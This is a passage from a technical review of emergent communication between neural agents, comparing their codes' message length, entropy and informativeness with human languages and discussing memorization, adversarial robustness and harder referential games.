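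- **Accuracy and time.** Pairs played a communication game, each letter took 1.2 seconds to send, and the fastest and most accurate pair won a bonus. Most pairs called the frequent object "zop" and used the long name for the rare one.
- **Accuracy only.** Pairs played the game, but names arrived instantly. Most used the long names for both objects.
- **Time only.** Participants worked alone and had to be quick. Most used "zop" for both.
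- **Neither.** Participants tended to avoid the ambiguous name, though some used it for the frequent object.

Only the combination of the two pressures reliably produced the law. Using "zop" for the frequent object identifies both objects with an average of 4 letters, while using long names for both takes 7. The messages carry 0.81 bits either way, so the two codes differ in length but not in information, as in the example with four meanings. About a third of the participants in this condition settled on something else, such as "zop" for the rare object. Kanwal and colleagues suspect that once a pair had fallen into such a habit, changing it would have caused too many mistakes.

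Chaabouni and colleagues compare their agents with the people who only had to be accurate. Neither group had a reason to be brief. But those people had a good reason to avoid the short name, because it was ambiguous, whereas the agents had plenty of short messages with only one meaning. The agents' preference for length itself comes from how their networks learn.

A closer human counterpart to the receiver's preference is listeners' need to recognize rare words. *Word Forms Reflect Trade-Offs Between Speaker Effort and Robust Listener Recognition* argues that speakers' wish to save effort competes with listeners' need for distinctive forms when a word is infrequent. Listeners' needs therefore lengthen mainly the rare words in human language, whereas the receiver's preference lengthened all messages in the agents' code.

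The law seems to come from speaking more than from learning. *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* (2025) reports that what participants produced followed the law, but the pattern did not strengthen as they passed the material on. The researchers suggest that pressures on production may be enough to explain the correlation in natural languages, which they describe as consistently weak. The UC Irvine abstract also reports that, over time within a language, words for a concept shorten as the concept becomes more frequent, as when "plane" overtook "airplane", but do not change otherwise.

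### Frequency or predictability?

Researchers disagree about what word length adapts to. In 2011, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson reported that in 11 languages a word's length depended more on how predictable it was from the two words before it than on its frequency. In "the early bird catches the worm", the last word gives the listener almost no new information, so a speaker loses little by making it short. They argued that people can take in information only up to a certain rate, and that words should be long enough to keep the rate near that limit. A word's length should then be proportional to its average surprisal, where surprisal is −log₂ of the word's probability in context.

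The group that studied "zop" also found that people can use shorter names when the meaning is predictable. In *Language-users choose short words in predictive contexts in an artificial language task*, Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017) made two objects equally frequent but paired each with a sentence in which it usually appeared. When participants had to be both quick and accurate, they used the short name where the sentence made the object predictable and the long name where the object was unexpected. They did not reliably do so in the other conditions. The experiment shows how speakers choose between two available forms, and those choices could eventually affect the vocabulary but needn't do so.

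In *Revisiting the Optimality of Word Lengths*, Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2023) challenge both the mathematics and the data. They show that making a word's length proportional to its average surprisal is not optimal, even if the goal is a steady rate of information. Suppose a word carries 2 bits in ten contexts and 24 bits in an eleventh, all equally likely, and listeners can take in 2 bits per letter. The average surprisal is 4 bits, which suggests a word of 2 letters. But in the eleventh context, that word would deliver 12 bits per letter. The average squared deviation from 2 bits per letter is 10 for a two-letter word and 2.86 for a seven-letter word. The correct formula adds the variance of surprisal, divided by its mean, to the average.

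They then tested all three predictions on Wikipedia text in 13 languages, estimating surprisal with neural language models. Frequency predicted word length with the smallest error in every language. It also had the highest correlation with length in every language except English, where average surprisal correlated more strongly (0.21 against 0.09). Surprisal estimates from better language models predicted length less well, apparently because weaker models' estimates follow frequency more closely. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) found that correcting an error in how researchers compute surprisal further weakened its correlation with English word lengths.

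The evidence now favors Zipf's original version, though not conclusively. Pimentel and colleagues had to ignore more of the constraints on real words, such as which sounds can follow each other, to derive the surprisal predictions than to derive Zipf's. This may have put surprisal at a disadvantage. Wikipedia is also written text, while the effort in question is mostly in speaking.

The agents can't help settle whether length depends on frequency or on predictability, because their inputs arrive one at a time, without context, so an input's predictability is its frequency. Ueda and Washio propose adding context to the game. They also expect that memory noise would affect a receiver more if it had context to remember, which might make it impatient without anyone designing it to be.

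## Is low entropy itself a human-like property?

Low entropy does not by itself make a code human-like. In Guess Number, agents' codes had about the lowest entropy the task allowed, and people's color vocabularies are simple for how accurate they are. But words in human texts have fairly high entropy, about 9 bits on average, and when researchers score agents' codes by how well they prepare a network to learn human languages, low-entropy codes tend to do worst. These findings are compatible because "entropy" refers to different quantities.

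### Three quantities

Message entropy, H(M), treats each whole message as a unit. The information between meanings and words, I(X;M), leaves out any variation in the message that has nothing to do with the meaning. Unigram entropy ignores messages altogether. To calculate it, researchers run all the messages together into one corpus and count how often each symbol occurs:

H₁ = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w),

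where p(w) is the symbol's share of the corpus. In a human text, w is a word or a piece of one. This is also the quantity that FiLex describes, since that model has word frequencies but no meanings.

When every message is a single symbol, unigram entropy and message entropy are the same. They differ when messages are longer, as the following codes for eight equally likely meanings show.

| Code | Messages | H(M) (bits) | I(X;M) (bits) | Unigram entropy (bits) |
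|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelled | aaa, aab, … bbb | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| One symbol each | a to h | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Synonyms | 16 symbols, two per meaning, picked at random | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Merged | ab, cd, ef, gh, each for two meanings | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The merged code conveys slightly less information than the spelled code, yet its unigram entropy is three times as high. Adding synonyms raises message entropy and unigram entropy without conveying more information. One code can therefore have lower entropy than another by one measure but not by the others.

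### What the claims about people rest on

Kharitonov and colleagues compare their agents with a human tendency to minimize "lexicon entropy", citing the studies of colors, containers and kinship. None of those studies measured unigram entropy. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured I(X;M) for colors and containers, and *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) describes how to apply the same measure to family terms. Kemp and Regier counted rules, which does not measure entropy.

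The comparison with colors and containers is still reasonable, because I(X;M) equals H(M) for a deterministic sender. But people vary in the words they choose. The information bottleneck does not penalize that variation, but other models do. *The Entropy of Words* (Bentz, Alikaniotis and colleagues, 2017) describes a family of models that minimize the entropy of words while maximizing the information words carry about meanings. Those models penalize synonyms because they give people more forms to learn.

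Unigram entropy is almost useless for judging whether a vocabulary is economical in one area of meaning. Suppose color words make up one in every thousand words of a text and have an entropy of 2 bits among themselves. Replacing them all with a single word would make it impossible to tell colors apart by name, but would lower the text's unigram entropy by only 0.002 bits.

### Word entropy across languages

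Bentz and colleagues estimated unigram entropy for 1,115 languages, using the first 50,000 words of Bible translations so that every text had the same content. They counted anything between spaces as a word. The average was 9.14 bits, with a standard deviation of 1.12, and no language was below 6 bits. Tok Pisin, Bislama and Sango were among the lowest, at around 6.7 bits, and Greenlandic Inuktitut and Ancient Hebrew were among the highest, at around 13.

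Bentz and colleagues explain this range by a trade-off between the pressures to be learnable and to be expressive. Words can't carry more information about meanings than their entropy, so a language with very low word entropy could express little. The distribution has a longer tail on the high-entropy side, which they take as a possible sign that the pressure to be expressive is stronger.

The evidence for these pressures is indirect. The range is wider than it looks in bits, since 6.7 bits corresponds to about 100 equally frequent words and 13 bits to about 8,000. High entropy also allows a language to be expressive but doesn't guarantee it, because words picked at random would have high entropy too.

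Much of the variation in word entropy comes from grammar. Turkish puts "in my house" into a single word, *evimde*, so it has many more word forms than English. In *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024) found that Turkish had the highest word entropy in their data, followed by Spanish and then English. Their 1.8 billion words of Turkish tweets contained 13.3 million different forms, compared with 2.8 million in the same amount of English. Informal writing also had higher entropy than formal writing. Higher word entropy doesn't show that Turkish speakers convey more per sentence, because they also need fewer words.

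Words are much more predictable in context. Bentz and colleagues also estimated the entropy rate, the uncertainty about the next word given all the words before it. This rate averaged 5.97 bits. The preceding text removed about 3.17 bits of uncertainty, and this figure varied little between languages (standard deviation 0.36). Unigram entropy does not reflect this structure, since shuffling the words of a text leaves the entropy unchanged.

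### Why small samples give low estimates

The simplest way to estimate entropy is to count how often each word occurs in a sample and put those frequencies into the formula. This "plug-in" estimate is too low on average, even though the frequencies are right on average.

For example, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If someone tosses it twice and estimates the entropy from the observed frequencies, the estimate is 0 bits when the tosses match and 1 bit when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. The average is too low because any chance imbalance makes the coin look more predictable than it is, whichever side it favors.

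A common remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds

(K − 1) / 2N

to the estimate, where K is the number of possible symbols and N is the sample size. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For the two tosses this adds 0.36 bits, bringing the average to 0.86.

The problem is worse for words, because most of them are rare and a small sample misses many. The plug-in estimate from a sample of N words can't exceed log₂ N bits, however rich the language is. Bentz and colleagues calculate an estimate of 3.2 bits for a 17-word passage from Genesis, where the maximum for that length is 4.1. They also estimated the entropy of one Zapotecan language of Mexico at slightly below 6 bits from a 1,067-word legal text, but above 8 bits from the Bible.

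Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, compared six estimators on word frequencies from five languages. They treated each full frequency list as the true distribution and drew samples of 100 to 100,000 words from it. Below about 2,000 words, the best estimator was one that gives extra weight to words a sample could easily have missed. With more data, the best was usually the Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek estimator, which averages over many possible distributions and was also Bentz and colleagues' main method. Nearly every alternative was more accurate than the plug-in estimate at every sample size.

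More data doesn't entirely remove the effect of text length. Bentz and colleagues call an estimate stable when its standard deviation over the next 10,000 words is below 0.1 bits. Estimates met this criterion by 50,000 words in all the languages they checked, but an estimate that rose steadily by 0.2 bits over those 10,000 words would also meet it. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues found that entropy depended on text length in all six of their corpora, each over a billion words long, as one would expect if new words keep appearing. Comparisons between languages are therefore safest when the texts are equally long, as they were in the Bible study.

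Estimates of mutual information, by contrast, tend to be too high. Researchers often calculate it as H(M) − H(M|X) and estimate the second term from much smaller samples, one for each meaning. They therefore underestimate the second term by more than the first, which makes the difference too large. Arora and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of how well adjectives and the nouns they modify predict each other. With the better estimator, the result for Spanish fell from 20.5 to 10.5 percent of its maximum, and for Arabic from 45 to 35 percent. The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages.

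The same bias should affect the complexity of color naming, because researchers estimate it from only about 25 speakers for most languages. If speakers use three words for a chip, the estimate would be about 0.06 bits too high under the Miller–Madow formula, which is small compared with the differences between languages. Chaabouni and colleagues took samples of the same size from their agents, so the bias should be similar for agents and humans.

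### A benchmark for human-like codes

To ask whether low entropy makes a code more human-like, researchers need a separate measure of likeness to human language. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *XferBench*, propose one based on a simple idea. If a code has the same kind of structure as human language, a network that has practiced on the code should learn a human language more easily. The benchmark works as follows:

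1. A small language model, with about 60 million parameters, learns to predict the next symbol in 15 million symbols of the agents' messages.
2. The researchers reset the parts of the model that represent individual symbols, so no vocabulary carries over.
3. The model then trains on 2 million tokens of Wikipedia text in a human language, where a token is a word or a piece of one.
4. The researchers measure how well it predicts new text in that language, using cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the next token. Lower is better.
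5. They repeat the last two steps for ten languages, including Basque, Finnish, Japanese and Urdu, and average the results.

In the first tests, scores ranged from about 5.2 to 5.5 nats, equivalent to choosing among roughly 180 to 240 equally likely tokens. Models first trained on other human languages did best, and models first trained on the agents' codes fell between those and models first trained on random symbols. The scores also predicted how well similar training worked for translating English into French, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.84.

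The benchmark uses only the messages, not what they refer to, so it doesn't measure whether a code means anything. In the same tests, meaningless strings of nested brackets scored about as well as most of the agents' codes. "Human-like" here means having statistical patterns that help a neural network learn human text.

### The search for better codes

In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen used this score to look for the best settings of a referential game. They varied ten settings, including vocabulary size, message length, network size and the number of distractors. An algorithm divided the settings tried so far into good and bad, then picked new combinations that resembled the good ones. They ran 1,171 games over four rounds, narrowing or shifting the ranges of the settings as they went. To save time, they scored each code on Danish alone. The Danish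 score predicts more than 95 percent of the variation in the full score.

The three best codes scored better than all the earlier agents' codes they were compared with, and better than Hindi, the worst-scoring human language, but they were still well behind Mandarin, French and Arabic. The best codes used about 1,000 of the roughly 10,000 symbols available to the agents. Agents' codes usually use far fewer. *ELCC* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) collected 73 corpora of agents' messages from eight systems, only one of which used more than 70 symbols.

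In the separate set of 411 games with random settings, the correlation between unigram entropy and score was −0.57, so codes with higher entropy tended to have lower, more human-like scores. Entropy accounts for about a third of the variation in scores. Part of the correlation may reflect the wide range of settings, which allowed codes with as few as two symbols and messages as short as one symbol.

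The best code is not economical in the way the Guess Number codes were. Each input had 11 attributes with six possible values, or 28.4 bits, and the receiver had to pick the target from 24 candidates. Identifying the target takes at most 4.6 bits, though a sender that can't see the distractors has to convey more. With 1,000 equally frequent symbols, a 16-symbol message like those used here could carry about 160 bits, more than five times the information in the input. The code therefore combines high unigram entropy with high redundancy within each message.

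The benchmark's corpus is too small to measure this code's message entropy. At 16 symbols per message, 15 million symbols make about 940,000 messages, so the measured entropy cannot exceed 19.8 bits. But the bias in unigram entropy is negligible at this size, about 0.001 bits even for a vocabulary of 30,000.

### High entropy as a requirement

Boldt and Mortensen conclude from a plot of unigram entropy against score that high entropy is necessary for a good score. No code or human language with low entropy scored well, and the best score improved steadily as entropy rose. They suggest that a model can't learn to reduce uncertainty about human text from data that contains little information.

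High entropy is not sufficient, however. Another search rewarded entropy directly, which is much faster to compute. It found codes about as good as the best earlier ones, but clearly worse than those from the search that used the benchmark. In the 2024 tests, training on random, equally frequent symbols was worse than no practice at all, even though such symbols have the highest unigram entropy a vocabulary allows.

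Hindi's low entropy comes from the way the benchmark splits text into tokens, so its poor score is weaker evidence that entropy matters than it seems. The Hindi corpus had an entropy of about 7 bits, against about 11 for the other human languages, and its score was as poor as that would predict. But the standard method works on bytes, the units in which computers store text. When Boldt and Mortensen encoded the same text in three languages this way, Hindi needed 2.1 million tokens, French 900,000 and Mandarin 470,000. When they split the text by characters instead, Hindi needed 840,000, slightly fewer than the other two, and all three got nearly the same score. Hindi's low entropy therefore came from smaller tokens, like the letters in the spelled code above, and not from Hindi being simpler than French.

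This also means that the 11 bits can't be compared directly with Bentz and colleagues' 9.14, which is for whole words in shorter texts. There is also no natural way to put agents on the same scale. The benchmark splits human text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 but leaves the agents' symbols as they are, and Boldt and Mortensen acknowledge that it is an open question whether those symbols correspond to words or to pieces of words.

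### Low entropy for a given score

They also conclude that agents' codes and human languages both have about the lowest entropy possible for their score. Few had both high entropy and a poor score, while artificial languages that the researchers wrote themselves often had both. Nothing in the agents' training rewarded low entropy or a good score, so Boldt and Mortensen see this as a sign of the same entropy minimization that Kharitonov and colleagues found.

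The comparison with artificial languages is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers generated four kinds, from random words to interleaved sets of nested brackets, and varied one property at a time. Some versions had flat word frequencies, and others repeated a corpus of only 1,000 tokens until it was long enough. These languages were likely to score poorly for their entropy. The agents' codes had an advantage because the plot included codes from the final round of the search, which the algorithm had steered towards good scores.

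The plot also measures a different kind of economy. In Guess Number, a code is economical if its messages carry no more than the receiver needs. In the plot, a language looks economical if its score is good for its unigram entropy, and the score depends heavily on how symbols follow one another. Shuffling all the words in a French corpus would leave its unigram entropy unchanged but remove the patterns that make it useful for practice, so the shuffled corpus would presumably score worse and look less economical. Being close to the lower limit may therefore show that a language has useful structure, but not that anything has pushed its entropy down.

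Boldt and Mortensen say that they have no theoretical model of these relationships and that the limit on the plot needs further analysis. All the search results come from one basic referential game, so other games might produce a different pattern.

The agents' symbols also don't follow Zipf's law of word frequency, the 1/r pattern that Chaabouni and colleagues gave their inputs in the experiments on message length. In the best codes, the common symbols were all similarly frequent, and frequency then dropped abruptly to almost zero. A thousand equally frequent symbols have an entropy of about 10 bits. A vocabulary that followed Zipf's law exactly would need about 17,000 words to match that. Two languages can therefore have the same unigram entropy even if one has a small set of equally common words and the other has a few very common words and thousands of rare ones.

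The researchers find the absence of rare words unsurprising because the game drew its inputs uniformly at random. To learn whether agents' word frequencies would ever look human, researchers would have to run the search with inputs that vary in frequency as much as the things people talk about.

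## What is gained and lost when a code carries only what the task needs?

An economical code leaves out information, which helps when that information is noise and hurts when someone later needs it. Earlier researchers had found that a neural network memorizes less of its training data, and is harder to mislead, when its training objective limits how much information it can pass on internally. A discrete channel seems to limit information without such an objective, so Kharitonov and colleagues looked at whether it might protect their agents in the same way.

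### Memorizing false labels

The researchers used the Image Classification game with ten classes and shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so the labels were unrelated to the digits. Networks can score well on such data only by memorizing a label for each picture, which doesn't help with new pictures. They trained the agents with Gumbel-Softmax at a temperature of 1 or 10. With correct labels, the agents reached 98 percent accuracy on new pictures at either temperature.

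For comparison, the researchers trained two versions without a discrete channel. In one, the sender's numbers went straight to the receiver. In the other, the numbers first passed through a softmax, which works like Gumbel-Softmax without the random noise.

| Channel | Training accuracy, all labels shuffled | Accuracy on new pictures, half the labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Nearly perfect within 150 epochs | Rose to about 97%, then fell |
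| Softmax without noise | Nearly perfect within 150 epochs | Rose to about 97%, then fell |
| Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 10 | 80% within 200 epochs | Rose to about 97%, then fell |
| Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 1 | Well below 20% after 200 epochs | Rose to about 97% and stayed high |

Random guessing is right 10 percent of the time. When half the labels were wrong, every version first learned from the correct ones. Then all except the agents at a temperature of 1 began to memorize the wrong labels too, and became less accurate on new pictures.

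Kharitonov and colleagues explain this by the amount of information that memorizing requires. If the two agents share the memorizing, the sender has to give the receiver a detailed description of each picture, which is hard through a discrete channel. To test this, they shuffled all the labels again and added a layer of 400 units either to the sender, just before the channel, or to the receiver, just after it. As they predicted, the layer helped about equally in either place at the higher temperature, but only in the sender at the lower temperature.

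The test also shows that a discrete channel limits memorizing but doesn't prevent it. False labels need no more information than true ones, because the message still only has to convey one of ten classes, or 3.3 bits. A sender that had memorized every label could pass them on with ten symbols, and a larger sender did memorize more. The channel keeps the receiver from helping to memorize, which leaves less of the combined network to do it.

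The link between this protection against memorizing and economical codes is also indirect. The version with an ordinary softmax memorized as easily as the direct connection, so the protection depends on the random noise in Gumbel-Softmax, and adding noise is a common way to reduce memorizing in all kinds of networks. The agents at a temperature of 1 had also begun to do better than guessing after 150 epochs, and training ended at 200, so they may have been slow to memorize rather than unable to.

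### Altered pictures

Kharitonov and colleagues also tested the agents on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. Their method changes every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x* = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)).

For a given perturbation size ε, agents trained at lower temperatures lost less accuracy. Those trained at a temperature of 0.1 did best, and they also outperformed the versions without a discrete channel.

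The attack relies on the gradient, so channel noise might have protected the agents merely by obscuring the gradient. The researchers therefore replaced Gumbel-Softmax with an ordinary softmax after training, and the results were virtually the same. They concluded that the agents had learned well-separated categories. But at such a low temperature, nearly all the weight is on one symbol, and small changes to a picture barely affect the weights. The gradient is then very small and may be a poor guide for an attacker. The researchers used only this one-step attack, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

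Small pictures of digits are also an easy case. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) trained agents to send fully discrete messages about photographs, then added random noise to what each agent saw. Accuracy fell by about 19 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, and by about 38 percent on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The sender and receiver got different noise, which made the test harder. Because there was no continuous channel for comparison, the study doesn't show whether discreteness helped, but it shows that a discrete channel doesn't guarantee robustness.

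### Telling photographs apart without naming them

The best-known example of what such codes leave out predates the work on entropy. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) studied a game that Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. Both agents see the same two photographs of objects from different categories, and the sender uses one of 100 symbols to tell the receiver which is the target. There were 463 categories, including beavers and bayonets. The agents received each photograph as 4,096 numbers from a vision network already trained to recognize objects, so they had ready access to information about categories. They succeeded in 96 of 100 runs.

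To find out what the agents had learned, the researchers compared how similar pairs of photographs were inside each network. The sender's and receiver's similarity scores correlated almost perfectly with each other (0.98) but only weakly with the vision network's (0.33). Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the vision network and −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the vision network and 0.94 in the sender. Photographs from the same category became less alike in the sender, whereas they would have become more alike if the agents had kept the categories and lost only the details.

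The agents were also right 95 percent of the time when lists of random numbers replaced the photographs, although the lists had no categories. When the researchers swapped which of two random lists was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99 percent of the time. Bouchacourt and Baroni infer that the symbols described how the target differed from the other input, not what the target was.

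The swap alone is weak evidence that the symbols lack fixed meanings, since a sender using fixed meanings would also change symbols whenever the two pictures had different ones. The researchers saw the same patterns with only two symbols, which is stronger evidence. If those two symbols had fixed meanings, a random pair of pictures would share a symbol at least half the time, and the receiver would be right in at most about 75 percent of rounds.

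Kharitonov and colleagues argue that we should expect this from economical codes. Naming one of about 500 categories takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Identifying which of two pictures is the target takes 1 bit if the sender can see both, for example with one symbol for "the brighter one" and another for "the darker one". Brightness is only an illustration, since the agents never received pixels and nobody has identified the property they used. The 2018 study didn't report message entropy, so economy is a plausible explanation that nobody has tested directly.

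Lazaridou and colleagues also designed a version in which the agents saw different photographs of the same two categories, to push them towards talking about categories. In Bouchacourt and Baroni's replication, only 19 of 100 runs succeeded. The best agents were right 83 percent of the time with new photographs and 87 percent with random numbers in place of photographs, so this version didn't get them to talk about categories.

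### Useful for one task, or informative in general

Tucker and colleagues' example of the passenger and the inattentive driver shows how far a code's usefulness for one task can differ from its informativeness. If all angles of the car are equally likely and 10 percent of them count as straight, the words "straight" and "veering" are perfect for keeping the car straight and carry 0.47 bits about the angle. The words "left" and "right" carry 1 bit but don't help with this task, because half of the acceptable angles fall under each word. If only 1 percent count as straight, "straight" and "veering" carry just 0.08 bits.

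Pressure towards the task minimum would therefore favor the less informative pair of words, and more strongly as the task narrows. That pair would be of little use if the passenger next had to say which way to turn. Tucker and colleagues tested whether rewarding informativeness makes codes more widely useful, by varying the weight on informativeness, λ_I, in the three-part objective they also used for color naming.

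The image experiment used ManyNames, a collection of 25,000 photographs, each with English names from about 36 people. People often name the same picture at different levels of detail, such as "bird" and "duck". The receiver had to pick the target from two photographs whose most common names differed, so the agents needed only one symbol per name to win. They were trained on photographs with a random fifth of the 442 most common names, then tested on photographs that nobody had called by any of those names.

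Agents with a higher λ_I did better on these unseen kinds of pictures, with every type of network. When λ_I was 0.1, they used few symbols regularly, and many of those mostly stood for shirts. At a higher λ_I, they developed separate symbols for things like donuts and horses, and gave an unseen picture of a sheep a symbol close to those for dogs and horses. Agents that combined four symbols in each message did best. In a harder test with 32 candidates, they were right about 60 percent of the time, more than three times as often as agents with ordinary one-hot symbols.

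The pretrained vision network that processed the photographs had probably seen many of the "unseen" kinds, so the result concerns what the code preserved rather than what the agents could recognize. Even a small complexity penalty can also do damage. At a weight of 0.01, agents with one-hot symbols never did better than chance, and the researchers had to remove the penalty for them.

Making the agents' code more informative did not always make it more like English. The researchers compared the agents' symbols with GloVe vectors, which represent English words according to the words that appear near them in text. For 100 photographs at a time, they measured the distances between the symbols and the distances between the English names, then correlated the two sets. For agents with symbols in a continuous space, the correlation was near zero when the code was uninformative, peaked when the code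 was about as informative as English names, and then fell. In another test, a simulated English speaker named photographs, and a simple mapping translated the names for the agents' receiver. The receiver's success rose until the agents' code was as informative as English, then leveled off because English names supplied no further detail.

Extra detail helped agents with new kinds of pictures but made their code less like English, so limiting complexity is useful for anyone who wants agents to communicate with people. The best amount of information depends on the purpose, though, and neither the code that carried only what the task needed nor the richest code resembled English most closely.

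In the navigation task, where the sender told the receiver where a target was, a higher λ_I (the weight on informativeness) led the agents to learn faster and earn more. The earlier *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2022) found the same when the target was always one of nine fixed landmarks. One likely reason is that rewarding informativeness encourages the sender to send distinct messages before the receiver has learned to act on them. The task itself also calls for informative messages, since the receiver needs to know exactly what the sender sees. The comparison is therefore better evidence about learning speed than about codes that serve several purposes. The coarser codes that developed under a higher complexity penalty left the agents farther from the target.

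### Games that demand more

Rewarding informativeness is one remedy. Another, which Kharitonov and colleagues suggest, is to give agents varied tasks that require a rich code.

In a referential game, the simplest way to make the code carry more information is to hide the distractors from the sender and add more of them. Suppose the sender sees only the target, all messages are equally frequent, and the receiver guesses whenever several candidates fit the message. To be right 99 percent of the time, the agents need about 50 messages (5.6 bits) with two candidates, 750 (9.6 bits) with 16, and 51,000 (15.6 bits) with 1,024.

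Chaabouni and colleagues trained agents on ImageNet with up to 1,024 candidate images. In a test with 16 candidates, nearly all agents scored above 99.7 percent, too close together to distinguish them. With 1,024 candidates, accuracy was 87.4 percent for agents trained with 64 candidates, 93.3 percent for those trained with 256, and 96.1 percent for those trained with 1,024.

The harder games also produced messages that were useful for other purposes. The researchers trained agents on CelebA, froze the senders, and taught new receivers to do other tasks using only the senders' messages.

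| Candidates in training | Original game, new photographs | New receiver identifies the person | New receiver recognizes attributes such as glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74.5% | 15.5% | 87.0% |
| 64 | 80.2% | 23.1% | 87.9% |
| 256 | 85.0% | 33.7% | 88.8% |
| 1,024 | 89.0% | 44.0% | 90.1% |

Agents trained on the hardest version of the game conveyed far more about who was in the picture than agents trained on easier versions, although the game never required them to identify people. When a receiver redrew faces from the messages, it reproduced gender, makeup and hair color fairly well, but not smiles.

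Training became unstable when the game was made harder by using 1,024 candidates, and average accuracy during training was only 76 percent until the researchers added a term that kept the sender from changing too quickly. The codes also remained tied to the kind of picture they had developed for. The accuracy of agents trained on ImageNet fell from 96 to 37 percent when they had to communicate about faces, though this was still far above chance. Two pairs that had been almost equally good on ImageNet scored 28 and 68 percent on faces, so codes that performed similarly in the original game could still differ greatly.

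A code with more bits doesn't necessarily carry more meaning. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that agents can succeed by turning each picture into a hash code, an arbitrary label computed from low-level details, perhaps even from pixels. A hash code can have as many bits as the game requires without describing what is in the picture.

Mu and Goodman's games address this by making low-level details useless. In the games described earlier, the targets were copies of one picture or the agents saw different pictures. In another game, both agents saw the same ten different targets, such as ten different red triangles. The table shows the agents' accuracy on games other than their own, where chance is 50 percent.

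| Tested on | Trained on copies of one picture | Trained on sets, same pictures | Trained on sets, different pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one picture | 98% | 91% | 83% |
| Sets, same pictures | 56% | 90% | 83% |
| Sets, different pictures | 50% | 90% | 82% |

Agents trained with a single picture could do almost nothing else, whereas those trained with sets managed all three games. However, they were less accurate on concepts they had not met in training. In the version with different pictures, agents scored 88 percent on familiar concepts and 75 percent on new ones. With photographs of birds, the advantage of sets was smaller but still clear.

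*Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication* (2022) extends the idea to concepts at several levels of abstraction, so the sender must sometimes communicate "red filled circle" and sometimes something more general. Its results suggest that such games also encourage messages built from meaningful parts.

Changing the loss can also help. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on handwritten digits with 10,000 possible messages. Agents that had to reconstruct the picture used about 2,520 different messages, while agents that had to pick it from 41 candidates used about 400. In a referential game like theirs, where the sender sees only the target, the best code in theory spreads pictures evenly over all available messages. The agents that picked from candidates therefore fell well short of a code that would have worked better, as the color-naming agents did.

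The researchers also measured how much pictures with the same message differed, compared with a random code that had groups of the same sizes. The differences were 64 percent smaller for reconstruction and 31 percent smaller for the referential game, in which agents pick from candidates. So the referential game didn't produce an arbitrary code, although their proof allows one, but its messages were much less consistent in meaning than those from reconstruction. The reconstruction agents were even better at picking out the digit from 41 candidates (88 against 79 percent), though the referential agents did better with pictures of colored shapes.

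All these remedies require the experimenter to know during training how much detail the agents will eventually need. A message meaning "dog" is enough if the other candidates are cars and airplanes, but not if they are dogs of other breeds. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) show that agents do worse when the task becomes more complex after training. Agents trained on pictures with one object or digit did worse on pictures with two, and agents trained with random distractors from ImageNet did worse when the distractors came from the same category as the target. Tucker and colleagues' agents have the same limitation, because their balance between complexity and informativeness is fixed once training ends.

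Samiei and colleagues let the sender adjust instead. Before communicating with a receiver, their sender learns to interpret its own messages by playing the game with itself. At test time, it checks whether its message would single out the target among the actual candidates and, if not, updates the part of its network that writes messages. This consistently improved accuracy on harder pictures and candidates, and the sender wrote more descriptive messages when the situation required them. The method takes extra computation for each new test, and a message that passes the check can still fail because the receiver may interpret it differently.
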